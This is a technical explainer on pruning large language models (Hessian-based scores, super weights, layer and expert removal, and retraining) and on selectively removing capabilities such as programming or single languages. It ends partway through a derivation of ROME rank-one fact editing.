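Each row of W produces its own output, so weights in different rows don't interact under this goal, and every row has the same Hessian, 2XXᵀ. For the matrix above, this Hessian has 4,096 by 4,096 entries. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) points out that the Hessian for all of W is block-diagonal. The blocks come from the choice of goal and don't show whether the model is modular, even though the Hessian looks like Simon's matrix for a decomposable system. Weights in different layers may still be strongly coupled, and the method doesn't account for this coupling.

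Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh's SparseGPT (2023) uses this smaller Hessian much as Optimal Brain Surgeon uses the full one. It works through the columns of the matrix in a fixed order, and whenever it deletes a weight, it adjusts the weights in the same row that it hasn't reached yet. Wanda, which Mingjie Sun and colleagues introduced soon afterwards, doesn't adjust the remaining weights. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes Wanda's score as a combination of a weight's magnitude and the norm of its input activations. This score follows from the diagonal of the Hessian, so Wanda is in effect Optimal Brain Damage applied to one layer at a time. The diagonal entry for input j is 2‖x_j‖², so deleting a weight w adds w²‖x_j‖² to the layer's squared error, and ranking weights by this increase is the same as ranking them by |w|·‖x_j‖.

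A weight of 0.1 on an input of typical size 100 contributes 10 to the output, while a weight of 1 on an input of size 1 contributes 1. Magnitude pruning would delete the first weight, and Wanda would delete the second. In the two-weight example, Wanda gives both weights the same score for any r. Deleting one of them at r = 0.9 produces an error of 0.5, which SparseGPT can reduce to 0.095.

*SVD-Surgeon* (2026) applies the same calculation to the singular values of a weight matrix, so each deletion removes a direction that may involve many neurons.

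Because H depends on the calibration texts, deleting a weight that matters only for other kinds of text appears to do little harm. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Wanda with English calibration texts to remove half of the 8 billion weights in Qwen3-8B. The model's accuracy at answering questions fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Calibrating on a balanced mixture of languages reduced the damage.

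### Single weights that a model can't lose

Ajay Jaiswal and colleagues reported in 2023 that magnitude pruning can remove 30–50% of a pretrained transformer's weights, without retraining, before performance collapses. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues found that removing a single well-chosen weight can destroy a model's ability to generate text.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment on five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. They measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to about as much uncertainty as a choice among 10 equally likely tokens. They also used ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions.

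| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 1B | 2 | 13 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo 7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

These weights are in the second matrix of an MLP layer, where they produce extremely large activations. Their positions hardly depend on the input text. In OLMo 1B, the same nine weights were among those producing the largest activations on all 1,000 passages that Subramanian and colleagues tried.

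The researchers deleted the two largest weights in these matrices in five other models, with no measurable effect. They take this as evidence that super weights are not universal. But they didn't search these models for weights that cause activation spikes, so the result shows more clearly that magnitude is a poor way to find super weights. One of the five was Llama 3.1 8B, which is closely related to a model that three deletions had ruined.

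Removing two weights left OLMo 7B unable to predict text, but it still answered 60.5% of the science questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. An answer counts as correct if the right option has a lower perplexity than the other three, which can still happen when all four perplexities are very high.

### Attention heads and layers

Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig reported in 2019 that a trained model can lose a large share of its attention heads with little effect on performance, and that some layers work with just one. Because one head can compensate for the loss of another, an engineer still has to test the effect of removing all the chosen heads together.

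Deleting a layer is simple in a transformer, because the residual stream can pass directly to the next layer. A common method compares the stream before and after each layer and deletes the layers where the cosine similarity is highest. But if a layer adds a vector at right angles to the stream and a tenth as long, the similarity is still 0.995, and later layers may depend on that vector.

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Andrey Gromov and colleagues, 2024) argued for removing deep layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports that this and similar studies removed 20–25% of the layers and kept over 80% of the original accuracy on classification benchmarks. Models that only have to represent text may tolerate even more pruning. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) pruned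 language models, then trained them to produce text embeddings (lists of numbers used for search). The training loss rose very little until 30–40% of the model was removed.

Late layers may be dispensable on multiple-choice tests because earlier layers have already determined the answer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, tracked where in the model the right option becomes predictable from the residual stream. They found a sharp transition, and removing layers before it made performance collapse, while removing layers after it had little effect.

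Tasks that require the model to write something also depend on other layers. Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Removing some layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) or HumanEval+ (short programming tasks), and these critical layers differed between models and tasks. Performance on summarising news articles was much less sensitive to layer removal.

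### Experts

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few experts for each token but has to keep all of them in memory, so removing experts saves a lot of memory. An engineer can delete the least useful experts or merge them into others. Deletion has done better in recent comparisons, although merging seems safer because it keeps something of every expert. *Dropping Experts, Recombining Neurons* (2025) warns that deleting whole experts may irreversibly lose important representations.

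*REAP the Experts* (2025) scores each expert by how much weight the router gives it and how large its output is, much as Wanda combines a weight with the size of its input. The paper reports nearly lossless compression on coding tasks for Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2, which are among the largest models in any of these studies. Merging experts instead of pruning them worked reasonably well on multiple-choice tests but poorly when the model had to generate text, especially when the number of experts was halved.

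The paper's explanation is that merging takes away the router's control over how the experts are mixed. Suppose the router mixes two experts' outputs as 0.9f₁ + 0.1f₂ for most tokens. A merged expert that outputs their average is off by 0.4(f₁ − f₂), while the first expert alone is off by only 0.1(f₁ − f₂). On tokens where the router reverses the proportions, the merged expert is still off by 0.4 times the difference, but the first expert alone is off by 0.9 times. Deleting the second expert therefore gives a lower mean squared error than merging if fewer than about 19% of tokens have the reversed proportions. Deletion gives a higher error when the router favors each expert about equally often, so the better method depends on how unevenly the router uses them.

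*Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) compared deleting experts with merging them in two models of about 30 billion weights each, using the tasks of a web-hosting company, such as writing marketing emails in several languages. Deletion was significantly better in 16 of 20 comparisons and merging in 2. With a quarter of the experts gone, Qwen3-30B kept 93.6% of its quality on generation tasks after deletion and 62.5% after merging, although the two versions were within a point of each other on standard benchmarks.

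The weakness may lie in particular merging methods rather than in merging itself. *SLEM* (2026) merges experts in a learned space, without calibration data, and reports that this preserves the original model's generative behaviour more closely. Deleting experts is also risky, because they can differ in importance as much as weights do. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a very small number of experts, found across open models, that are pivotal to the computation.

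### Which abilities fail first

Averages such as perplexity can miss damage that ruins long answers. Suppose that pruning raises the chance of a serious error from 1 in 10,000 tokens to 1 in 1,000. Perplexity may hardly change, and one-word answers stay about as reliable. But if errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, the share of 2,000-token answers without a serious error falls from 82% to 14%. The weak interactions between subsystems that Simon described also add up over time.

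Pruning harms even short answers more when the model has to write them than when it only has to choose one. Wen and colleagues took questions that the original Qwen3-8B answered correctly in both formats, and retested the model on them after using Wanda to remove half its weights. For 12% of the questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali, the pruned model could still pick the right option but could no longer write the answer. In these cases, the first token of the right answer had typically dropped from first to third or fourth in the model's ranking, so a model that always writes its top-ranked token gets the answer wrong.

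Pruned models could often still produce the right answer when sampled repeatedly. On a set of 100 questions per language, pruning lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions for which at least one of ten random samples was right fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Getting those right answers in practice would still require a way to pick the correct sample. Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning tends to rank right answers lower rather than erase them. However, their prompts included a passage of text to answer from, so the experiment mostly tests whether a pruned model can still find an answer in its prompt and provides less evidence about facts stored in the weights. The pattern also depends on model size. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights kept nearly all their multiple-choice accuracy, while smaller ones lost at least as much accuracy on multiple-choice questions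 as on written answers.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, often fail because they don't stop writing. Nguyen and colleagues pruned several of them with SparseGPT and gave them math problems that the unpruned versions had solved. The table shows the results for two of the models, each with about 7 billion weights.

| Model and share of weights removed | Correct | Never finished | Finished with a wrong answer |
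| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 50% | 91.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 60% | 77.8% | 16.8% | 5.4% |
| OpenThinker3, 50% | 79.3% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| OpenThinker3, 60% | 63.6% | 29.8% | 6.6% |

Almost all the additional failures at 60% come from answers that hit the limit of 16,384 tokens. Raising the limit to 65,536 tokens hardly improved accuracy on a set of competition problems, because the models kept repeating themselves. When the DeepSeek model with half its weights removed continued the original model's correct reasoning, one repetitive paragraph followed another 28% of the time, compared with 3% for the unpruned model.

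The pruned models could still identify the right place to stop, though heavier pruning damaged this ability. At the point where the unpruned DeepSeek model ended its reasoning on the competition problems, the version with 60% of its weights removed gave the end marker a probability of 0.96. With 70% removed, the probability fell to 0.04. Nguyen and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that separates continuations that finish from those that loop. Adding it while the model runs improved termination and accuracy without retraining. At 60% pruning, only about 40% of the unfinished chains of thought on the main mathematics test already contained the right answer, so a failure to stop doesn't describe every case.

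Removing layers can damage a model's ability to calculate. Shrestha and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. Accuracy dropped substantially when they removed certain layers near the middle, and rambling can't explain the drop because the model only had to write one digit. In one word problem, a pruned model set up the steps correctly but multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. In programming tasks, removing layer 23 of Qwen2.5 made unmatched brackets much more common.

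*Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) seems to give the opposite advice. It describes removing 60–70% of a model as safe for applications that rely heavily on reasoning, but recommends staying below 40% for question answering. The disagreement may come from the tests, because many benchmarks labeled "reasoning" are multiple-choice. The results of Nguyen and colleagues and of Shrestha and colleagues suggest that such heavy pruning is risky for long written solutions.

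### What retraining restores

Retraining can make up for a good deal of pruning. After retraining, the digit network of Le Cun and colleagues performed almost as well as before with 60% of its weights gone, twice the share at which their predictions began to fail. But retraining can't always correct a bad choice. Hassibi and Stork trained a network with nine weights to compute XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is on) and removed one weight. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each chose a different weight. Further gradient descent could not bring the error back to zero after the first two methods' choices, while Optimal Brain Surgeon, which also adjusts the remaining weights, left a network that was already perfect. Large models have far more room to compensate, so this example shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does.

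In large models, retraining restores some abilities much better than others. Shrestha and colleagues removed 25% of the layers from several models, then retrained each pruned model on answers the original model had written to a set of prompts. This worked better than training on the dataset's own answers. Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 90% of its original performance on classification tasks but only 63.4% on tasks that require writing.

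They then made recovery as easy as they could by retraining all the remaining weights on solutions to GSM8K problems and testing on other GSM8K problems. Llama rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning. Mistral 7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning. Because the training and test problems came from the same task, irrelevant training data can't explain the remaining gaps.

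More training data may help, but the one large example Shrestha and colleagues examined recovered poorly. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth has half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. After pruning, Nvidia trained it to imitate the original on about 94 billion tokens. The original model scored 58% on the single-digit sums and the pruned one 13%, and further fine-tuning didn't restore the ability. Nvidia reported better results after additional training on mathematics, code and instructions, which the public version didn't receive. Shrestha and colleagues therefore claim only that full recovery is hard without a large budget, not that it is impossible.

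A pruned model may recover its performance through a different mechanism. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes an attempt to repair OLMo 1B after deleting one super weight. Training a small change to one row of a weight matrix recovered about 93% of the lost performance. The change spread the function over other weights, in a direction orthogonal to the original, rather than recreating the missing weight. This was a single informal experiment on a small model.

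## Removing one capability from a trained model

Engineers who prune a model to save memory usually want to keep all its abilities, but pruning can also remove one ability on purpose. This involves deleting the components that the ability depends on most and other abilities depend on least. Pruning can also cause selective damage by accident. For example, pruning with English calibration texts damaged Qwen3-8B's Swahili far more than its English. Researchers have tried to selectively remove programming ability, single languages and individual concepts. The largest model in the removal experiments described here has 70 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the largest current models.

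### Scoring neurons on two sets of text

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, call their method selective pruning. It takes a forget set and a retain set and works as follows:

1. Run the model on both sets and record the activations of every neuron.
2. Calculate each neuron's importance to each set, usually as its average absolute activation there.
3. Give each neuron the score importance(forget) / (importance(retain) + ε), where ε is a small constant.
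4. Delete the neurons with the highest scores, for example the top 2%, by setting their incoming and outgoing weights to zero.
5. Measure the model's performance on both sets, then start again with the pruned model, until it has lost enough of the target ability or too much of everything else.

The method assumes that a neuron's activation is close to zero on most inputs and moves away from zero when the neuron contributes. The table below shows three invented neurons, with ε = 0.01.

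| Neuron | Importance to forget set | Importance to retain set | Score | Score without ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| specific to the target | 2.0 | 0.1 | 18.2 | 20.0 |
| shared | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| idle | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.18 | 2.0 |

Ranking neurons by their activation on the forget set alone would delete the shared neuron first, even though it matters almost as much for the retained text. Ranking by the ratio deletes the specific neuron first. Without ε, the idle neuron would come second, because two tiny numbers can have a large ratio. The method would then waste deletions on neurons that do nothing.

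The score depends only on how active a neuron is, so it ignores the size of the neuron's outgoing weights and what later layers do with its output. It also treats each neuron separately. Repeating the measurement after each round of deletions partly guards against self-repair, since a backup neuron that becomes active after one round can get a high score in the next. Deleting the same number of neurons in a single step worked about as well at first. Later, coding performance sometimes improved as more neurons were deleted.

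### Removing the ability to program

Pochinkov and Schoots used code from GitHub as the forget set. The retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, without the parts labelled as from GitHub. They tested models from the OPT, Galactica, Pythia and RoBERTa families with up to about 7 billion weights, and measured how often each model's top prediction for the next token was right.

In OPT-6.7B, reducing accuracy on code by about 35% also reduced accuracy on general text by 5%. Reducing it by about 80% reduced accuracy on general text by 20%. Removing the first part of the ability therefore did proportionally less damage to general text than removing the rest. For each 1% lost on general text, accuracy on code fell by about 7% at first and about 3% after that. When perplexity on code rose 64-fold, perplexity on general text doubled, which is serious damage for a model that people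 want to keep using.

Early experiments with this method, on OPT and Galactica models, summarised a whole pruning run in one number. Plot the share of general accuracy that remains against the share of coding accuracy that remains. If pruning harms both equally, the run follows the diagonal from the top right corner to zero. If it removes all coding ability first, the run follows the top edge of the plot and drops only at the end. Twice the area under the curve is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, and the separability is

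100 × |1 − twice the area|.

The larger models reached roughly 65–75% and the smaller ones 45–65%.

If a run consists of two straight lines that meet where a share g of the general accuracy and a share s of the coding accuracy remain, twice the area is 1 + g − s, so the separability is g − s. A run that bends where 80% of general accuracy and 20% of coding accuracy remain therefore scores 60%. A separability of 70% can mean that the model has lost 30% of its general accuracy by the time coding accuracy reaches zero. It doesn't mean that 70% of the coding ability can be removed without any loss of general accuracy. The measure also covers the whole run until the model is useless, although an engineer would stop much earlier.

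The early experiments suggested that attention heads are more general than MLP neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots compared the two by recording the largest gap during a run between the accuracy lost on code and on the Pile. An attention neuron here is one coordinate of a head's output before the head writes it to the residual stream.

| Model | Gap after deleting MLP neurons | Gap after deleting attention neurons |
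| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Deleting whole attention heads was the least selective method. On a related accuracy measure, it produced gaps of 15 to 19 points in OPT, Galactica and Pythia, compared with 35 to 38 for deleting attention neurons and 39 to 66 for deleting MLP neurons.

This doesn't necessarily contradict *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, which found that tasks mostly share MLP layers and that attention heads are more often specific to one task. That paper counted whole MLP layers. A layer contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can both need the layer while relying on different neurons in it.

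Pythia is the only one of the four model families in the table with no advantage for MLP neurons, and the only one trained without dropout. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to spread each ability over more neurons and make it harder to separate, but their results suggest the opposite. Filan, Hod and colleagues also found that small image classifiers were more clustered when trained with dropout. The language models differ in their training data and design as well, so this comparison can't establish that dropout is the cause.

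Some targets were much easier to remove than programming, and others much harder. In an image classifier trained on 100 classes, selective pruning lowered accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was much less successful, with a separability in the early experiments of about 20–35% for the larger models and 0–20% for the smaller ones. Python shares loops, functions, brackets and much else with other languages, so few neurons matter for Python alone.

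Even a neuron with a high score can be vital to the whole model. Pochinkov and Schoots tried to stop Llama 2 7B from writing toxic comments by deleting 0.5% each of its MLP neurons and attention neurons. The share of toxic outputs fell from 1.5% to zero, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second round of deletions of the same size, MMLU accuracy fell to zero and perplexity rose above 100,000. They suspect that they had deleted MLP neurons with very large activations, which affect how the model rescales the residual stream. The collapse resembles the effect of deleting a super weight, and a ratio between two sets of text does not predict it.

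They also expect pruning to remove an ability more thoroughly than methods that only suppress it, but they did not test this by retraining the pruned models. They do not know whether the models had lost knowledge of programming or just the ability to handle text that looks like code.

### Neurons for one language

Languages make a good test because researchers can translate the same content and compare how a model handles it. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for MLP neurons that are active mainly in one or two of seven languages. For each neuron, they measured the share of tokens in each language for which its activation is above zero. They then rescaled the seven shares to add up to 1, giving p_k for language k, and calculated the entropy

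−Σ_k p_k log p_k.

A neuron that is equally active in all seven languages has an entropy of log 7, or 1.95. One that is active on 60% of Chinese tokens and 1% of the tokens in each of the other languages has an entropy of 0.47. The researchers selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those that were rarely active in any language. In Llama 2 70B, they selected about 23,000 neurons, mostly in the first and last few layers.

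When Tang and colleagues set one language's neurons to zero, perplexity rose mainly in that language. The damage to written answers was less selective. They had Llama 2 70B answer open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The intact model scored between 2.86 and 4.30, and switching off random neurons changed the scores by at most 0.26. The table shows the changes, calculated from the published scores.

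| Neurons switched off | Change in that language | Average change in the other five | Largest change in another language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.48 | French, −0.63 |
| French | −1.69 | −0.64 | Spanish, −1.22 |
| Spanish | −1.50 | −0.82 | French, −1.62 |
| Vietnamese | −0.96 | −0.62 | Spanish, −1.02 |
| Indonesian | −1.32 | −0.62 | French, −1.09 |
| Japanese | −1.02 | −0.61 | Chinese, −1.09 |

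In three of the six rows, another language's score fell more than the target's. Chinese and Vietnamese still show a double dissociation, because switching off the Chinese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score by only 0.06, and switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Chinese score by 0.37. French and Spanish don't, because switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the French score slightly more than the Spanish score. The scores are only a rough guide, since they come from an automatic grader and some were low to begin with.

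Related languages seem to share neurons. Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlapped, probably because the two languages share characters. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied the same entropy method to 21 languages in four newer models with 8 to 32 billion weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, about three quarters of the Swedish neurons were also Danish neurons, and vice versa. Languages with non-Latin scripts had more neurons of their own and shared very few with Latin-script languages. But related languages may not always share neurons. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites earlier work in which similar languages shared few neurons in models such as BLOOM.

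English is hard to isolate. Llama 2 70B had only 836 English neurons, compared with about 5,000 to 6,200 for each of the other languages. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also found the fewest neurons for English across several models. According to the paper, this is probably because English dominates the training data, so the features a model learns from it are broad and spread out. If so, much of what a model uses for English also serves everything else.

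### Removing directions instead of neurons

A model may also represent a language along directions that don't line up with neurons. To find them, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a few directions at a time, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) selected the dictionary directions that were active in each of 100 sentences in a language, then discarded those that were active just as reliably on random sequences of tokens. The discarded directions mostly respond to things like punctuation and spaces. In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than five directions per language were usually left at the layer they examined.

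They then removed the two strongest directions from the residual stream at one layer after another, using the projection I − ddᵀ. This raised the loss substantially in the target language and barely changed it in the others, making it more selective than deleting neurons. English was again the exception, as removing its directions did almost nothing at most layers. The test measured prediction loss but not the quality of written answers, where the neuron experiments had shown the most damage to other languages.

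*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested whether such directions interact. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several French directions together had a synergistic effect on French text, but not on text in other languages. Testing the directions one at a time would therefore underestimate how much the model's handling of French depends on them.

### Removing a language or its script

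Many of the language-specific neurons these methods find may be tied to a language's written form. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, converted texts from non-Latin scripts into Latin letters. Hindi in its usual script and romanised Hindi had largely separate sets of language-specific neurons, although the sentences were the same. The romanised text also shared almost none of these neurons with English. Shuffling the words of a sentence changed the sets much less, so the neurons seem to respond more to which tokens appear than to grammar. The pattern held in models of up to 9 billion weights, even though the larger ones could translate romanised text fairly well.

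An engineer who removed Hindi using only texts in its usual script could therefore leave much of the model's romanised Hindi intact. Verma and colleagues did not test this directly, but the experiment with Llama 2 70B had a similar result. After the neurons for Simplified Chinese were switched off, the model was asked to describe the view from the top of Mount Everest. It still wrote about standing on the summit, but in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English.

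Blocking one language may make a model switch to another. When Gurgurov and colleagues asked questions in English and switched off the neurons of widely used languages one after another, the models fell back on the next most probable language. Such a switch can also make perplexity misleading. When Verma and colleagues replaced the activations of neurons specific to Hindi script in Llama 3.2 1B with their averages for English, perplexity fell to 31% of its original value, but the output had collapsed into fluent English and the model had not improved at Hindi. In Llama 3 8B, perplexity rose nearly eightfold in the corresponding test.

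Verma and colleagues also switched off the neurons that stayed specific to a language when the words were shuffled. In Llama 3.2 1B, this multiplied perplexity by 2.79 in Hindi but only by 1.12 in English. Switching off the neurons that were specific only when the words were in order had little effect in either language.

Deleting weights that matter across languages does far more damage. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to find weights important for English, Chinese and French alike, and weights especially important for one of them. Setting the top 1% of the shared weights to zero raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.75 to about 3.8 million.

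Cui and colleagues deleted the top 1% of the weights specific to one language, which left most of the model's function intact. They judged the damage mainly by how well the model's activations predicted brain scans of people listening to a story in their native language. In Mistral-8B, the predictions worsened most for speakers of the language whose weights were deleted. Deleting the weights for English or French affected predictions for speakers of both languages more than for Chinese speakers. Brain prediction is an indirect measure and does not show how well the damaged models could still write in each language.

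### Deleting the vector for one concept

Some removals target a single concept rather than a whole skill. To find where a model encodes a concept, researchers can multiply the vector that an MLP neuron writes to the residual stream by the matrix that turns the stream into logits. The result shows which tokens the vector makes more likely. If the top tokens all relate to one subject, the vector probably encodes that subject. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* to find vectors for hundreds of concepts in two open models.

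Existing unlearning methods changed the concept vectors in the models' weights very little and mostly suppressed the knowledge while the model was running. Ablating the vectors directly did remove the knowledge and also made the models less vulnerable to attacks designed to bring it back. A model that no longer produces text about a concept may therefore still have that concept's vector almost unchanged in its weights.

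This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that some edits change an answer but leave the original information readable inside the model. It is harder to compare with Lee and colleagues' finding that unlearning works about equally well in the wrong place, because they didn't test whether the knowledge could be recovered. Hong and colleagues' benchmark also includes only concepts that have a recognisable vector. Knowledge spread over many vectors, none with a clear subject, would not show up in this search, and deleting one vector might hardly affect it.

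### Removing experts

The selective score is easy to adapt to a mixture-of-experts model, which already has separate parts. An engineer can replace a neuron's average activation with the router weight times the size of the expert's output, as *REAP the Experts* does, and calculate the ratio between the forget set and the retain set. This can remove a capability cleanly only if the router sends different subjects to different experts, which ordinary training doesn't require.

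Albert Jiang and colleagues, in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), found no obvious assignment of experts by topic in Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model with eight experts per layer that uses two for each token. The model distributed papers on physics and mathematics, biology abstracts and philosophy texts over its experts in much the same way. Routing did depend on surface features, such as the indentation in program code. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in *OLMoE* (2024), found clearer specialisation in a model with 64 smaller experts per layer that uses eight for each token. Some of its experts handled far more than their share of scientific papers or GitHub code, while general web text was spread more evenly.

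Even a specialised expert does only part of the processing for each token. Suppose a router sends each token to eight of 64 experts, so that each expert would be active on 12.5% of tokens if all were used equally. One expert is instead active on half of all code tokens and 5% of other tokens. Deleting it would affect code tokens ten times as often as other tokens, but each affected token would still get its other seven experts, and the router would replace the missing one with its next choice. Removing programming ability would therefore probably take deleting a group of experts across many layers, and each additional deletion would also affect the other text that expert processes.

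Results from pruning for size are weak evidence about whether separate parts of a model handle different subjects. Qwen3-30B kept most of its quality on a company's writing tasks without a quarter of its experts, but the deleted experts could have handled other subjects or duplicated what the remaining ones do.

### Which capabilities separate

The capabilities that were easiest to remove from language models have a distinctive vocabulary. Program code and Chinese text contain many tokens that rarely appear in English prose, so some neurons are active on code or Chinese but inactive on English prose. These neurons get extreme scores, and deleting them does little damage to other capabilities. Python's vocabulary is less distinctive when compared with other code, as is French's when compared with Spanish.

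For code, Pochinkov and Schoots also measured accuracy without the 50 most common tokens, and their method was slightly more selective by that measure. The separation therefore involves more than common symbols such as brackets and line breaks, although names and keywords typical of code could still account for much of it.

A capability that is rare in the training data can still, it seems, be separate from others in the network. Gurgurov and colleagues found 1,492 neurons specific to Tibetan in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 681 for Chinese, even though "Toy Models of Superposition" suggests that rare features are the most likely to share their directions with others. But the method Gurgurov and colleagues used only compares languages with one another. A neuron that counts as specific to Tibetan could also respond to unusual symbols in code or mathematics, and deleting it would then harm the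 model's performance there.

Abilities were hard to separate when much other text depended on them, such as English in a model trained mainly on English, or whatever is stored in weights that every language needs. Much of the knowledge that people most want to remove is probably closer to these cases than to a foreign script. A text about making a pathogen more dangerous uses largely the same words as a text about vaccines, and understanding either takes much of the same biology.

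## Editing a single fact in the weights

Correcting one fact is a much smaller change than removing a language or the ability to program. The best-known editing methods treat a weight matrix as a memory and write one new entry into it, using the change that disturbs the existing entries least. The same mathematics can be used to calculate what fraction of the edit any other input will receive. None of the edited models described here had more than 20 billion weights so, as before, the results may not hold for the largest models.

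### An MLP layer as a memory

Let k be the neuron activations in an MLP layer and W the layer's second matrix, so that the output is v = Wk. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) call k a key and v a value. When a model has just read "Space Needle", the key represents the subject, and the value carries information about it, such as its city. Mor Geva and colleagues had earlier described each neuron as a separate memory entry, but in the version used for editing, a key is a pattern over all the neurons in the layer.

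If all the keys had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, the matrix W = Σ v_i k_iᵀ would return every value exactly, because multiplying W by a key would make every term zero except that key's own. A layer can store at most as many entries this way as it has neurons. With more entries, it can at best minimise the total squared error Σ‖Wk_i − v_i‖². Meng and colleagues assume that training has already brought W to this minimum. This is an idealisation, since nobody trains the matrix on a list of keys and values.

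### The ROME update

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a fact in three steps:

1. Find the key k* for the subject. ROME averages the activations at the subject's last token over about 50 short random texts that end with the subject.
2. Find a value v* that produces the new answer. Gradient descent adjusts the layer's output at that token until the model says, for example, that the Space Needle is in Paris. A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
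3. Change W to a new matrix Ŵ that returns v* for k* and disturbs the old entries as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let K hold the old keys as columns, let V hold their values, and let C = KKᵀ. Because W minimises the squared error, WC = VKᵀ. Minimising ½‖ŴK − V‖² under the condition Ŵk* = v*, with a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ, gives

ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ.

Subtracting the equation for W leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ. Let r = v* − Wk* be the difference between the new value and the one the layer returns now. The condition Ŵk* = v* then fixes Λ, and the change to the weights is

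Δ = r k*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The update to the weight matrix is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, which is why the method is called rank-one. It adds a single stored fact but can change every weight in the matrix.

Nobody has a list of all the old keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from activations on Wikipedia text. Multiplying C by a constant doesn't affect Δ, so the average of kkᵀ works as well as the sum. This average is the covariance of the keys without subtracting their mean. Optimal Brain Surgeon solves nearly the same problem, but it requires one weight to become zero, while ROME requires one key to return a new value.

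### How much of an edit other inputs receive

For any other key k, the output of the layer changes by Δk = α(k)·r, where

α(k) = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

This spill-over fraction, α, is 1 for k* itself, and the layer's output for another key stays the same exactly when α is zero. An edit is therefore local at this layer if α is near zero for every input the edit shouldn't affect. For other ways of naming the same subject, α should be near 1.

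Suppose that k* = (1, 0) and that an unrelated fact has the key k = (0.6, 0.8). If C is the identity matrix, α(k) is the dot product of the two keys, so the unrelated fact receives 60% of the change. If the two coordinates still have a variance of 1 but have a covariance of 0.5, then C⁻¹k* is proportional to (1, −0.5) and α(k) = k₁ − 0.5k₂. The unrelated fact then receives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or 20%, of the change.

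| Other key | C is the identity | Covariance of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | 20% |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 60% | 100% |
| (0, 1) | 0% | −50% |

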